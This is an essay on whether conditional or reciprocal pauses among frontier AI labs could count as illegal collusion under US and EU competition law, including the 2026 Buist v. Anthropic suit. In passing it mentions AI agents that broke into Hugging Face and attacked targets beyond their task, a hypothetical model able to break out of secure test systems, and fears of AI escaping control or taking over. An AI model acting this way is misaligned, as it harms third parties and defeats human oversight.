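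In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed giving the decision to an outside body. This would be a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator that oversees Wall Street under federal supervision. It would start by testing models before release and could go as far as "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". A lab would qualify as a Frontier Lab by its models' benchmark scores, wherever it was based. Hassabis told Axios that the other major lab leaders agreed at a high level (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, July 14, 2026). He did not say what Google DeepMind would do if the body were never created.

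Two weeks later, employees of competing labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. None of the signatories promised to pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" now but want to be able to have one later.

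A request to a government is legally safer than a deal among labs, but two details bring this one closer to direct coordination. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like labs to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily" before the government gets involved.

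Chief executives have come closest to a conditional promise in spoken remarks. According to the campaign group Stop The AI Race, Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. The group also reports that Amodei said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. Altman said after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but he did not make this conditional on what rivals do. Amodei made a longer case for pacing in a September essay.

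Stop The AI Race wants every chief executive to go further and publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same", according to the writer Robin Sloan, who joined one of its marches in San Francisco. This is the clearest of the reciprocal pause commitments, but campaigners wrote it, and no chief executive has made it in those words.

### What each proposal settles

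| Proposal | Kind | Trigger | What others must do | Verification | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Promise | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | Accept help; no one else stops | None stated | Not stated | OpenAI, with details agreed case by case |
| Future of Life Institute letter | Request to labs, then governments | Immediate, for training above GPT-4 | All key actors stop | Required, no method given | Not stated, but at least six months | Labs, or governments if labs fail to act |
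| Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement | Proposed contract | A model fails danger tests | Other signatories pause similar models | Third party tests the models | Developers meet safety thresholds | Third party judges the tests |
| Anthropic essay | Prediction | Left open | Developers at or near the frontier also stop | Required, but the systems do not exist | Left open | Left open |
| Hassabis essay | Proposal for a US body | The situation is serious enough | All Frontier Labs slow down | Model tests; no check on a slowdown given | Not stated | Apparently the standards body |
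| *Pacing the Frontier* | Request to the US government | None | Progress slows across the frontier | Tools still to be developed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Stop The AI Race demand | Demand for a promise | Other labs pause | Every major lab in the world pauses | Must be credible, no method given | Not stated | Each chief executive |

Two researchers with no frontier models of their own wrote the most complete proposal. In their own statements, the developers leave open the terms that would bind them most. This isn't necessarily bad faith, because a company cannot set the terms of a joint pause by itself.

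Few of the proposals say how long a pause would last, though a longer pause may be harder to sustain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between rival countries in which computing power keeps growing after the research stops. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret project could reach the capability frontier frozen by the pause, and the less time the other side would have to respond. A verification system that is fast enough at first may therefore become too slow. In one worked example, monitoring can sustain cooperation only through month 18.9.

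### The case against pausing alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model that gives some support to Anthropic's claim that a lone pause would mainly change who leads. In the model, three labs advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way, and 69 months under a common rule, with a 6% chance. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the comparisons between cases are more informative than the absolute figures.

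While the labs race, each accounts for a third of the hazard. If one lab removed its third and the others changed nothing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 60%. Gan finds that rivals would slow down in response to a large enough restraint, but only partly.

A voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold in Gan's model either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. A racing lab would accept another month's delay only if that month removed about 33 times as much hazard as the labs would require if they acted together. Most of the difference comes from the prize for being ahead. But that prize is the only reason a lab in the model wants the lead, and the result would weaken if being first were worth less than the companies expect.

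The argument is also weaker for short pauses. The Future of Life Institute reasoned in 2023 that six months was too short for outsiders to catch up, and by the same logic a company with a comfortable lead could pause briefly and stay ahead.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, criticized the chief executives who signed the July statement: "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

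### Waiting for everyone else

Sinofsky's complaint points to a weakness in conditional promises, which make a joint pause possible but need something else to start it. Two companies that have each promised "I pause if you pause" can keep their word by both pausing or by both carrying on indefinitely, each waiting for the other.

The condition is harder to meet in a larger group, because a single unwilling member can block the pause. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of meeting the condition, all ten would meet it only about 35% of the time. A condition that covers every major lab in the world would require all the Chinese companies to agree, as SFist (2026) noted of the protesters' demand. The economist Christian Catalini raised the same problem about the July statement, asking "why would China wait?" if the US labs paced themselves.

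The broader the condition, the less the promise is likely to constrain the company that makes it. Anthropic's condition also requires verification systems that nobody has built, and until somebody does, the company can favor a pause and continue development at full speed. Its plan to help build those systems is some evidence that it is sincere, but for now an insincere company could take the same position without giving up much.

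Labs can reduce the time they spend waiting for each other by starting with steps they can take alone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends that a lab publish its decisions, name who holds each power and state where it draws the line. None of these steps requires the lab to slow down or reveal what its models can do. They give rivals something to check, but do little to bring a pause closer.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a more direct solution, aimed at employees. Each signatory would agree to stop working on advancing AI for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab signed the same pledge, so nobody who signed early would have to stop alone. Companies could copy the design by counting labs instead of employees. But competitors would first have to settle which labs counted, how many had to sign and how long they would all stop, and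 a plaintiff would want to examine how they did so.

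## When a conditional promise becomes an agreement

A plaintiff who challenged a joint AI pause would probably have to prove the agreement from what the developers said and did. Courts developed their approach to such proof in disputes over cinema tickets, weedkiller, telephone service and guitars, and they mostly ask whether each firm would have acted as it did without some assurance about the others. A developer's promise to pause only if its rivals pause is strong evidence that it would not have paused without that assurance.

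### Inferring an agreement from conduct

In July 1934 R. J. O'Donnell, who managed two affiliated cinema chains in Texas and New Mexico, wrote to the local managers of eight film distributors, listing all eight as addressees on each letter. He said his main chain, Interstate Circuit, would keep showing the distributors' best films at its top prices only if they stopped other cinemas from later showing those films for less than 25 cents or in a double bill. Most of these cinemas charged 15 cents or less. The distributors imposed both terms in the same four Texas cities, and none accepted a similar demand for the Rio Grande Valley.

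In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred that the distributors had agreed with one another, although the government had no direct testimony that they had. Each distributor knew from the letter that the other seven were considering the same proposal. Each risked losing the independent cinemas' business if it imposed the terms alone, but could expect higher profits if all of them did. The terms were also a radical change from past practice. The distributors weakened their defense by calling local managers to deny any agreement, rather than the senior officials who had negotiated with Interstate.

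The Court added that it did not need to find a prior agreement among the distributors. It was enough that they joined the plan "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited". A broad reading would put AI developers at risk whenever one publicly proposed a joint pause and the others then paused.

The Court was more cautious fifteen years later. The owner of the Crest, a new suburban cinema in Baltimore, asked each of the major distributors for newly released films. All of them refused, keeping those films for eight downtown cinemas. The government had already won a case against the same distributors for conspiring to impose similar restrictions. But each could explain its refusal independently, since the Crest drew its audience from an area less than a tenth the size of a downtown cinema's. Justice Clark (1954), in *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp*,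 wrote that the crucial question was whether the conduct came from "independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express". A tacit agreement therefore still counts as an agreement under Section 1, but conscious parallelism, in which rivals act alike because each watches the others without agreeing, is lawful by itself.

*Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) set the standard for proving an agreement. Monsanto, which made herbicides, had dropped Spray-Rite, a discount distributor, after other distributors complained about its prices. The Supreme Court held that this sequence of events was not enough to prove an agreement, and that a plaintiff also needed evidence that tended to exclude the possibility that the firms had acted independently. Spray-Rite still won because it had evidence that Monsanto pressed other distributors to keep to its suggested prices and that at least one had promised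 to comply. Judge Diane Wood later explained in *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2000) that a plaintiff does not have to rule out every innocent explanation.

In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, Justice Souter (2007) addressed what a plaintiff must allege for a case to proceed. Telephone subscribers had sued regional phone companies that stayed out of one another's territories. They quoted the chief executive of one company, Qwest, as saying that competing in another company's territory might earn a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". Although the executive had given a moral reason not to compete, the Court held that the complaint should be dismissed. Plaintiffs had to state enough facts to suggest an earlier agreement, and parallel conduct that could just as well be independent did not suggest one.

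Souter was concerned partly about cost. If a complaint survives, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives, which is expensive enough to push some defendants into settling weak claims. In a case about an AI pause, the plaintiffs could demand what the developers' leaders had written to and about each other. Some complaints do survive. The Second Circuit (2010) revived one against Sony and other record companies because it contained enough facts to suggest an agreement.

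### Plus factors

Courts may infer an agreement from parallel conduct when there is additional evidence, known as plus factors, such as acts against a firm's own interest. The Ninth Circuit gave its fullest account of plus factors in 2015, in *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (available on FindLaw). Its approach matters here because the court hears federal appeals from California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters.

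Guitar Center, which made nearly a third of all retail sales of musical instruments in the country, pressed five guitar makers, including Fender and Gibson, to set minimum prices at which any shop could advertise their products, and all five did. Customers alleged that the makers had also agreed with one another, and cited six "plus factors" as evidence. The court rejected all six and upheld the dismissal of the claim.

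| Alleged plus factor | Why the court rejected it | What it might mean for an AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| The makers had a common motive | Any firm that could earn more from higher prices has this motive | Every developer would like relief from the race, so the wish alone proves little |
| They acted against their own interests | Guitar Center offered each maker large orders in return | This is strong evidence if a developer had no reason to stop alone |
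| They adopted similar policies at the same time | They did so over several years | Pauses that began within days of each other would look worse |
| The FTC had investigated their trade association | The FTC had not alleged an agreement among the makers | An official inquiry adds little unless it concerns an actual agreement |
| They attended the association's meetings | Exchanging information there is normal and often useful | Membership of an industry safety body would prove little by itself |
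| Prices rose while sales fell | The figures included other firms' products, and costs or demand could explain them | A slower run of releases could come from technical trouble or a shortage of chips |

The dissenting judge thought the majority should have weighed the factors together instead of one at a time. He would have let the customers look for evidence before deciding whether their theory was plausible. Judges can read the same facts differently at this stage, before anyone has seen the companies' files.

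Developers could still face a claim of parallel conduct if they paused on slightly different terms. When the Ninth Circuit (2023) revived a case about inductors, a type of electronic component, it held that parallel prices need not be identical if they are similar and reasonably close in time.

### A pause that pays only if rivals join

The guitar opinion also explains when an act against self-interest becomes good evidence of an agreement. In a market with few sellers, a firm can raise its price first, wait to see whether the others follow, and cut the price again if they don't. Because the firm risks little by trying this, high prices can spread without any agreement. But in FindLaw's text of the opinion, the court also describes a move so "perilous" without advance agreement that no reasonable firm would make it alone. If no reasonable guitar maker would have adopted the policy without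 assurances about the other makers, the court wrote, that would suggest collusion.

A long pause in AI development fits the second description fairly well, because pausing alone gave a developer its worst result in the payoff example. Suppose two developers each say publicly that stopping alone would be pointless, and both then stop for a year. A plaintiff could quote those statements to show that neither would have stopped without expecting the other to do the same.

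A developer could answer in two ways. It could point out that a short pause resembles a price rise that a firm can quickly withdraw. OpenAI took the risk of pausing alone for two weeks in August 2026. Or the developer could show that it feared an accident enough to pause regardless of what its rivals did, in which case the pause served its own interests and the inference fails. Internal test results from before the pause would strongly support this second answer. So would a policy that already required a halt at that level of danger, because the developer could show that it had decided what to do before it knew its rivals' plans.

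The longer a pause lasts, the harder it is to explain as a unilateral decision. A developer that stayed paused for six months while a competitor overtook it would need a very good reason of its own. Without one, a plaintiff would suggest that it was relying on someone else's promise.

### "I'll stop if they stop"

The closest precedent for a reciprocal pause comes from the toy industry. By the early 1990s Toys "R" Us sold about a fifth of all toys in the United States and was usually the large toy makers' most important customer. It was losing its reputation for low prices to warehouse clubs such as Costco, which marked toys up by about 9%, compared with 30% at Toys "R" Us. At the 1992 Toy Fair, where retailers place their Christmas orders, the company told its suppliers about a new policy on sales to the clubs. It then met with each supplier separately and asked what the supplier intended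 to do. About ten toy makers eventually agreed to sell the clubs only special items or combination packs, so that shoppers couldn't compare prices.

The toy makers did not want to do this because the clubs were a growing and profitable outlet, and each maker feared that a rival would keep selling to them and take its business. Toys "R" Us dealt with that fear by carrying messages between the makers. Its head of merchandising testified that the message was "I'll stop if they stop". A Mattel executive said his company's decision was "based on the fact that competition would do the same", and a Hasbro executive gave much the same explanation. The FTC found that at least seven makers had joined on the condition that their competitors did too. Toys "R" Us then took complaints about makers that broke the arrangement.

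On appeal, Toys "R" Us argued that it had only separate deals with its suppliers, each of which had good reason to please its biggest customer. Wood accepted that some evidence supported this view. But the toy makers had wanted to depend less on Toys "R" Us, and their executives had testified that they would go along only if they were sure their competitors were doing the same. "That is a horizontal agreement," she wrote, meaning an agreement among competitors, and she upheld the FTC's finding that the boycott was illegal per se.

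This was a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors' separate deals with one central party can amount to an agreement among the competitors. The toy makers did not have to meet to form one. An outside body that passed conditional promises between AI developers could also be the central party, even if its own purpose was safety.

Guitar Center had also pressured its suppliers one by one, yet the customers who sued the guitar makers lost. The cases differ mostly in the evidence about why each supplier complied. The customers' own complaint described an independent reason for each guitar maker to comply, and it contained nothing like the testimony from Mattel and Hasbro. Without the conditional promises, the toy case might have looked much more like the guitar case.

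The toy case is weaker authority than it first appears because the appeals court had to accept the FTC's findings if substantial evidence supported them. The court decided only that the agency could reasonably infer an agreement among the makers, and one FTC commissioner thought the evidence for it was too thin. The ruling also leaves firms free to choose their own terms. The FTC (1998) wrote in its original decision that it was not interfering with a trader's right to announce alone the terms on which it will deal. Toys "R" Us went beyond that right by negotiating its suppliers' promises and telling each supplier what the others would do.

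The boycott's effects were also large enough to count against Toys "R" Us. The clubs' share of national toy sales rose from 1.5% to 1.9% in the year before the boycott, then fell to 1.4% by 1995. Costco's toy sales grew by 51% between 1991 and 1993, then fell by 1.6% while its total sales grew by 19.5%. A court reviewing an AI pause would likewise want to know what customers had lost, such as a model they could otherwise have bought.

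### An offer on an earnings call

The FTC brought a case against Valassis Communications over a conditional proposal the company had made in public, and the case did not depend on anyone accepting it. Valassis and News America were the only two US publishers of the coupon booklets in Sunday newspapers. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Valassis Communications, Inc* (2006), Valassis raised its minimum price by 5% in June 2001 and waited for News America to follow. News America kept its prices down and won customers. Valassis gave up after eight months, and by 2004 the price war had reduced the price of a full page from $6 to below $5 per thousand booklets.

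On July 22, 2004, Valassis's chief executive, Alan Schultz, opened a call with stock analysts by announcing a new strategy. His executives knew that News America would be listening. Valassis would stop trying to win back half the market and would defend its existing customers at whatever price was necessary, but it would charge News America's customers at least $6, well above the going rate. It had already offered lower prices to four of those customers, and those offers would expire on August 1. Schultz said he expected News America's intentions to be visible in the market soon. If News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers, he said, "then we will go back to our previous strategy".

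The FTC called this an invitation to collude and challenged it under Section 5 of the FTC Act, without alleging that News America had accepted. Valassis settled, and the commissioners approved the settlement 5-0. According to the FTC, the 20-year order barred the company from inviting a competitor to fix prices or divide up customers, but still let it tell investors about its strategy and make disclosures required by securities law. Valassis admitted no violation and no court ruled on the theory, so the case is better evidence of what the FTC will challenge than of what a judge would hold.

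Schultz's proposal had the same parts as a workable pause commitment. He identified the rival, said what each side would give up, set a starting date, explained how Valassis would check compliance, and threatened to resume competing if the rival did not cooperate. Anthropic's June essay leaves most of these terms open. A developer that specified them would make its promise more useful for safety, but also more like Schultz's proposal on the earnings call.

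The FTC alleged that Valassis had no legitimate business purpose for its remarks, and considered that analysts would not ordinarily have received so much detail. The same allegation would be harder to prove against an AI developer that made a safety promise, because governments, customers and the public all have reasons to know when the company would stop. The allegation would be easier to prove if the announcement contained details that only a rival could use.

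An unaccepted offer carries less financial risk than an agreement because only the FTC, not private plaintiffs, can enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the FTC usually seeks an order about future conduct. But some invitations can violate the Sherman Act's ban on attempted monopolization. In 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, telephoned the head of Braniff, told him to raise his fares by 20%, and promised to raise American's the next morning. Braniff's head recorded the call and did not accept. Section 1 did not apply without an agreement, so the Justice Department sued for attempted monopolization, and a federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed in 1984. That theory depended on the two airlines' dominance at Dallas–Fort Worth, and it would be harder to use in a market with several strong AI developers.

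### Offer, acceptance, prediction and reaction

Much of the legal risk depends on what a company asks a rival to do. Suppose Alder and Birch are rival developers. If Alder's chief executive says that the industry will probably slow down next year, she is making a prediction. She hasn't promised anything, and Birch cannot change what Alder does by agreeing with her. If she says that Alder will stop training larger models on March 1 provided Birch does too, she has made an offer, because Birch can bring about Alder's pause by pausing too.

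A company that says "we expect to pause if our rivals do" is still making an offer, even though it is worded as a prediction, because the company controls whether the prediction comes true. The softer wording helps the company, since a rival has less reason to rely on it and a plaintiff has a weaker document to quote. But Schultz also presented his proposal as a strategy and a set of expectations, and the FTC was not persuaded.

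Birch could accept without replying. In *Interstate Circuit*, the Supreme Court wrote that competitors could form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to take part in a plan that restrained trade, even if they had not agreed beforehand. So if Birch stopped on March 1 because Alder had promised to stop as well, a court could treat the pause as acceptance. *Monsanto* gives Birch a partial defense. In that case, the Court said that a distributor did not agree to a suggested price just by charging it. The plaintiff also needed evidence that the manufacturer had sought the distributor's agreement and that the distributor had communicated it. It is uncertain how far this protects competitors who answer a public offer only by their conduct, and a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

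A reaction is different because Birch decides for its own reasons. Suppose Alder announces that it is stopping work because its new model can break out of secure test systems. Birch then tests its own model, finds the same ability and stops too. Alder's announcement caused Birch to act, but Birch did not stop in exchange for anything, and would have stopped even if Alder had since resumed. From outside, this pause might look identical to one made in exchange for Alder's. A court would distinguish them by the record of why Birch stopped and what would have made it start again.

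Saying "I will if you will" is therefore stronger evidence of an agreement than two similar pauses. A court can only guess from parallel conduct whether each firm would have acted alone, and under *Twombly* a guess is not enough. A firm that makes its action conditional on its rival's has said that it would not act alone, which is much of what *Monsanto* requires a plaintiff to show. It has also told the rival what the rival would get in return for pausing. The plaintiff must still prove that the rival accepted.

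If two AI developers, Alder and Birch, each published a commitment to pause if the other did, a plaintiff could argue that they had agreed as soon as the second commitment appeared. The Sherman Act punishes the agreement itself, so a plaintiff seeking only an injunction might not have to wait for a pause to begin. The companies could respond that each had only stated a policy and that neither was yet obliged to do anything. No court has decided this question for AI developers, but Alder and Birch would be in a weaker position if they had discussed the wording beforehand.

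### Is watching a pause worse than watching a price?

A defender of reciprocal pauses might say that this treats AI companies too harshly. In a passage that Souter quotes, the Supreme Court described conscious parallelism as "not in itself unlawful," even though rivals who watch one another's prices may charge customers more. If companies may lawfully watch one another's prices for profit, it seems odd to forbid them to watch one another's pauses for safety.

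The argument is right that a developer does not make an agreement merely by seeing a rival stop and independently deciding to stop as well, and nothing in these cases supports treating pauses more harshly than prices. But in a reciprocal commitment, the developer also tells its rivals in advance how it will respond to them, so it should be compared to a firm that announces it will raise its price if its competitor does.

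In 2001 Valassis raised its price, hoping that News America would follow, and withdrew the increase when it didn't. On a 2004 earnings call, Valassis stated the terms on which it would stop competing for News America's customers. The FTC described the earlier price rise in its complaint but brought charges only over the call. This suggests that a firm faces much less legal risk if it acts first and states no conditions, even if it openly hopes its rival will follow.

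Watching rivals is also less useful for coordinating pauses than for coordinating prices. Customers see prices and report a rival's discounts, so a firm that raises its price soon learns whether the others have followed. Customers can't see whether a rival has halted training. A firm can also reverse a price rise within days, while a developer that paused for months may not recover its position. Developers could probably restrain themselves in parallel without an agreement if the steps were brief and visible, such as delaying a release, but a long halt in training would need the kind of verification that is itself evidence of an agreement.

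Some proposals explicitly call a pause an agreement. In a list of ways for AI labs to work together, Felstead defines a developmental pause as an "agreement to pause development if certain safety thresholds are breached". That accurately describes what many advocates want, but a developer that adopted it could hardly claim later that it had only watched its rivals and acted independently.

### Concerted practices in Europe

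European Union law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without an agreement. Firms may still adapt to what their rivals do, but direct or indirect contact that reduces uncertainty about their future conduct can be enough to create a problem. The European Commission applied this idea to public announcements by fourteen container shipping lines, which had regularly announced intended price increases weeks in advance, usually giving only the size of the increase. The Commission was concerned that the announcements gave customers little information about the full price and did not bind the carriers, who could use them to test one another's intentions. In July 2016 it accepted commitments from the carriers,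 without finding that they had broken the law. For three years, they would not announce increases alone, and any price they announced would include its main components, appear no more than 31 days before it took effect, and be a binding maximum. This makes wording difficult for a developer that operates in both jurisdictions. Precise conditions made the Valassis proposal look like an offer, but the Commission might see a vague statement that the company can withdraw at any time as a way of sounding out its rivals.

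## The September 2026 slowdown statements and Buist v. Anthropic

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, the class action over an alleged AI slowdown, rely mostly on executives' public statements from September 12 to 15, 2026. None of those executives said "I'll pause if you pause". The court will have to decide whether one chief executive's call to slow down, followed by his rivals' approval, could amount to the agreement that Section 1 requires.

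### Four days of statements

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they are, rather than halting training.

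Amodei proposed three steps. One was for each company to give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now". Another was for frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He wrote that some useful forms of this coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". The last was for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

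Fortune quotes him as writing that the government should mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. Officials would not need to take part, he wrote, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Sam Altman replied within hours, in a statement quoted in Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the Frontier*. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote, adding that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called the commitment to independent evaluators a great idea, "and we will do the same". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, replied, "Dario is right". Fortune reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with the proposals that day.

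On Monday, the day President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but wrote that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work.

On Tuesday Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been engaging with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He saw no need for a waiver for the three to coordinate on safety, and cited airlines as an industry whose members already help each other with safety. In these remarks he spoke of safety, not of slowing down. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites people familiar with the talks, who said the three companies had been discussing an industry standards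 body even before Amodei's essay appeared.

### What the subscribers allege

The suit followed on Friday, September 18, as case number 3:26-cv-10693 in the Northern District of California. The four named plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under Section 1 and want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

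The plaintiffs treat the speed of improvement as a kind of output. They argue that AI companies harm their customers by agreeing that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", just as carmakers who agree to make fewer cars leave buyers with less to choose from. A subscriber would keep paying the same price for a product that improved more slowly.

The complaint, as quoted by Stan, alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The proposal is Amodei's essay, the acceptance is the response to it, and the confirmation is presumably Lehane's briefing. Stan reports that the complaint's factual sources are all executives' public statements or press reports, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

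The plaintiffs also allege earlier contact, including a working group that had operated since July. That detail comes from *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary on the complaint that Hetzscholdt credits to ChatGPT, so it needs checking against the filing. If it is accurate, it may matter more than anything the executives posted on September 12, because a court will want to know what the companies said to each other as well as what they said publicly.

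The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could escape human control and kill everyone if private agreements among for-profit companies governed its safety. According to Hetzscholdt, the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, and Fortune reports that they do not object to the companies asking for an antitrust exemption either.

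News coverage up to early December describes the filing but no answer from the defendants, motion to dismiss or ruling, so no court has yet tested the allegations. That is not surprising after eleven weeks, because a defendant that waives formal service has 60 days to respond under the federal rules, and judges often allow more time in large class actions.

### Offer, acceptance, decision or request

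The plaintiffs' phrase treats the September statements as a single exchange. Taken one at a time, they fall into several categories.

| Statement | Closest category | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | Independent decision | He also wants governments to require this of rivals |
| Amodei: companies should coordinate on limits to the rate of progress | Offer, or at least an invitation | He sets no limit, date or condition, and says some of it needs government support |
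| Amodei: the government should issue a narrow waiver | Request for law | The plaintiffs use it as evidence of guilty knowledge |
| Altman: "we will do the same" | Acceptance in form | It concerns evaluators, not speed |
| Altman: "we need to pace the frontier" | Opinion | It answers a proposal for joint limits |
| Musk: "Dario is right" | Opinion | It could cover the whole essay or any part of it |
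| Altman: OpenAI need not wait for an exemption | Independent decision | The work he means to begin may involve rivals |
| Lehane: talks have gone on for several weeks | Confirmation of contact | It does not show that the companies agreed on anything |
| Lehane: OpenAI would support bipartisan bills | Request for law | None |

Amodei's remarks on coordination come closest to an offer, but they leave out most of what a rival would need to accept. When the chief executive of Valassis addressed his competitor on an earnings call, he gave a price, a date and a threat to resume the price war. Amodei did not say how much Anthropic would slow down, or that it would slow down if OpenAI did. The commitment he did make, on evaluators, took effect regardless of what anyone else did.

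Amodei's essay might fit better as an invitation to collude, since he openly proposed that competitors limit how fast they improve their products. The subscribers cannot use that theory, however, and it would also have to account for his request in the same essay for the government's permission and help.

Altman's "we will do the same" sounds most like acceptance. But hiring evaluators does not by itself take anything away from customers, and OpenAI could copy the idea for the same reason it might copy a popular product feature. The plaintiffs' best reply is that Amodei, in the essay, calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying "any pacing commitments", which would mean Altman agreed to the monitoring system for a slowdown before anyone had set its terms. This is a fair inference about what the evaluators might eventually do, but weak evidence that a slowdown had already been arranged.

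### A common plan or a shared opinion

The public statements contain no ceiling on training, no schedule and no length of delay, so nothing in them suggests that OpenAI would have broken a promise to Anthropic by beginning its largest ever training run on September 16. If OpenAI had turned evaluators away, it would have gone back on its word, but about transparency rather than training. Musk's three-word statement is even harder to break, because a person can think that an industry should slow down and still intend to compete as hard as ever until it does.

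The plaintiffs do not have to produce a complete set of terms, and *Interstate Circuit* helps them. Like the film distributors in that case, everyone who answered Amodei knew that their rivals had received the same proposal. He had also explained why a company would prefer joint action, writing that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

But the distributors then acted on the proposal, and the Court inferred their agreement largely from what they did. The subscribers sued six days after the essay, when there was little conduct from which to infer an agreement. OpenAI's August pause came before the essay, and Anthropic had publicly declined to join it. OpenAI's next halt began on September 20, two days after the filing. The original complaint therefore depends heavily on statements, though an amended one could include later events.

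The timing causes a second problem for the plaintiffs. Even if they prove an agreement, they must show that it harmed them, and Hetzscholdt considers this their weakest point. They would need to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without an agreement that was at most a few months old.

The AI plaintiffs can point to less parallel conduct than the telephone subscribers in *Twombly* could, but they have more evidence of contact, because a senior OpenAI official confirmed weeks of engagement with two of the other defendants. Hetzscholdt thinks they have a respectable argument for reaching discovery, where they could demand internal messages, but not proof of a forbidden agreement. That seems about right, provided the contact was about pace. If the three companies instead discussed how to test models or report break-ins, the talks would look like the trade association meetings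 that the Ninth Circuit found unremarkable in the guitar case.

The evidence is also uneven across the four defendants. Neither Lehane nor The Information said SpaceXAI was in the talks, so the case against it seems to depend mostly on Musk's reply. A judge could dismiss the claims against SpaceXAI and let the case proceed against the other three.

The three companies' next steps may matter more than their leaders' posts. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are going ahead with their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body will add little to the plaintiffs' case if it publishes tests that each company applies as it sees fit, but setting how fast members may train new models would give the plaintiffs the common plan that the September statements lack.

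### What the waiver request proves

The complaint has a section on what the plaintiffs call consciousness of antitrust risk. As Stan describes it, the plaintiffs first cite Amodei's statement that certain conversations would need a waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, Lehane said that the companies had already been talking for weeks. The plaintiffs add that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to do any of this. They conclude that the companies knew they were coordinating and chose to continue.

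A more innocent reading is that Amodei saw a legal problem and asked the government to solve it before it arose. He wrote that some coordination "will require" support, which suggests he thought it had not happened yet. Companies ask whether plans are legal before acting on them, and often drop them when the answer is no. If asking counted as an admission of wrongdoing, careful companies would stop asking.

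The plaintiffs' sequence also combines one company's doubts with another company's decision. Amodei thought a waiver was necessary, while Altman thought it wasn't. To treat their views as a single guilty state of mind, a court would have to assume that the two were already acting together, which is what the plaintiffs are trying to prove.

OpenAI's own doubts weaken this defense. According to Hetzscholdt, WIRED reported before the suit that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown could violate antitrust law. But Altman said that "the work of providing this confidence" could begin without an exemption, and that phrase is vague enough to mean evaluators and safety reports. The plaintiffs need evidence that OpenAI went ahead with the slowdown it had asked about, rather than something milder that its lawyers considered safe.

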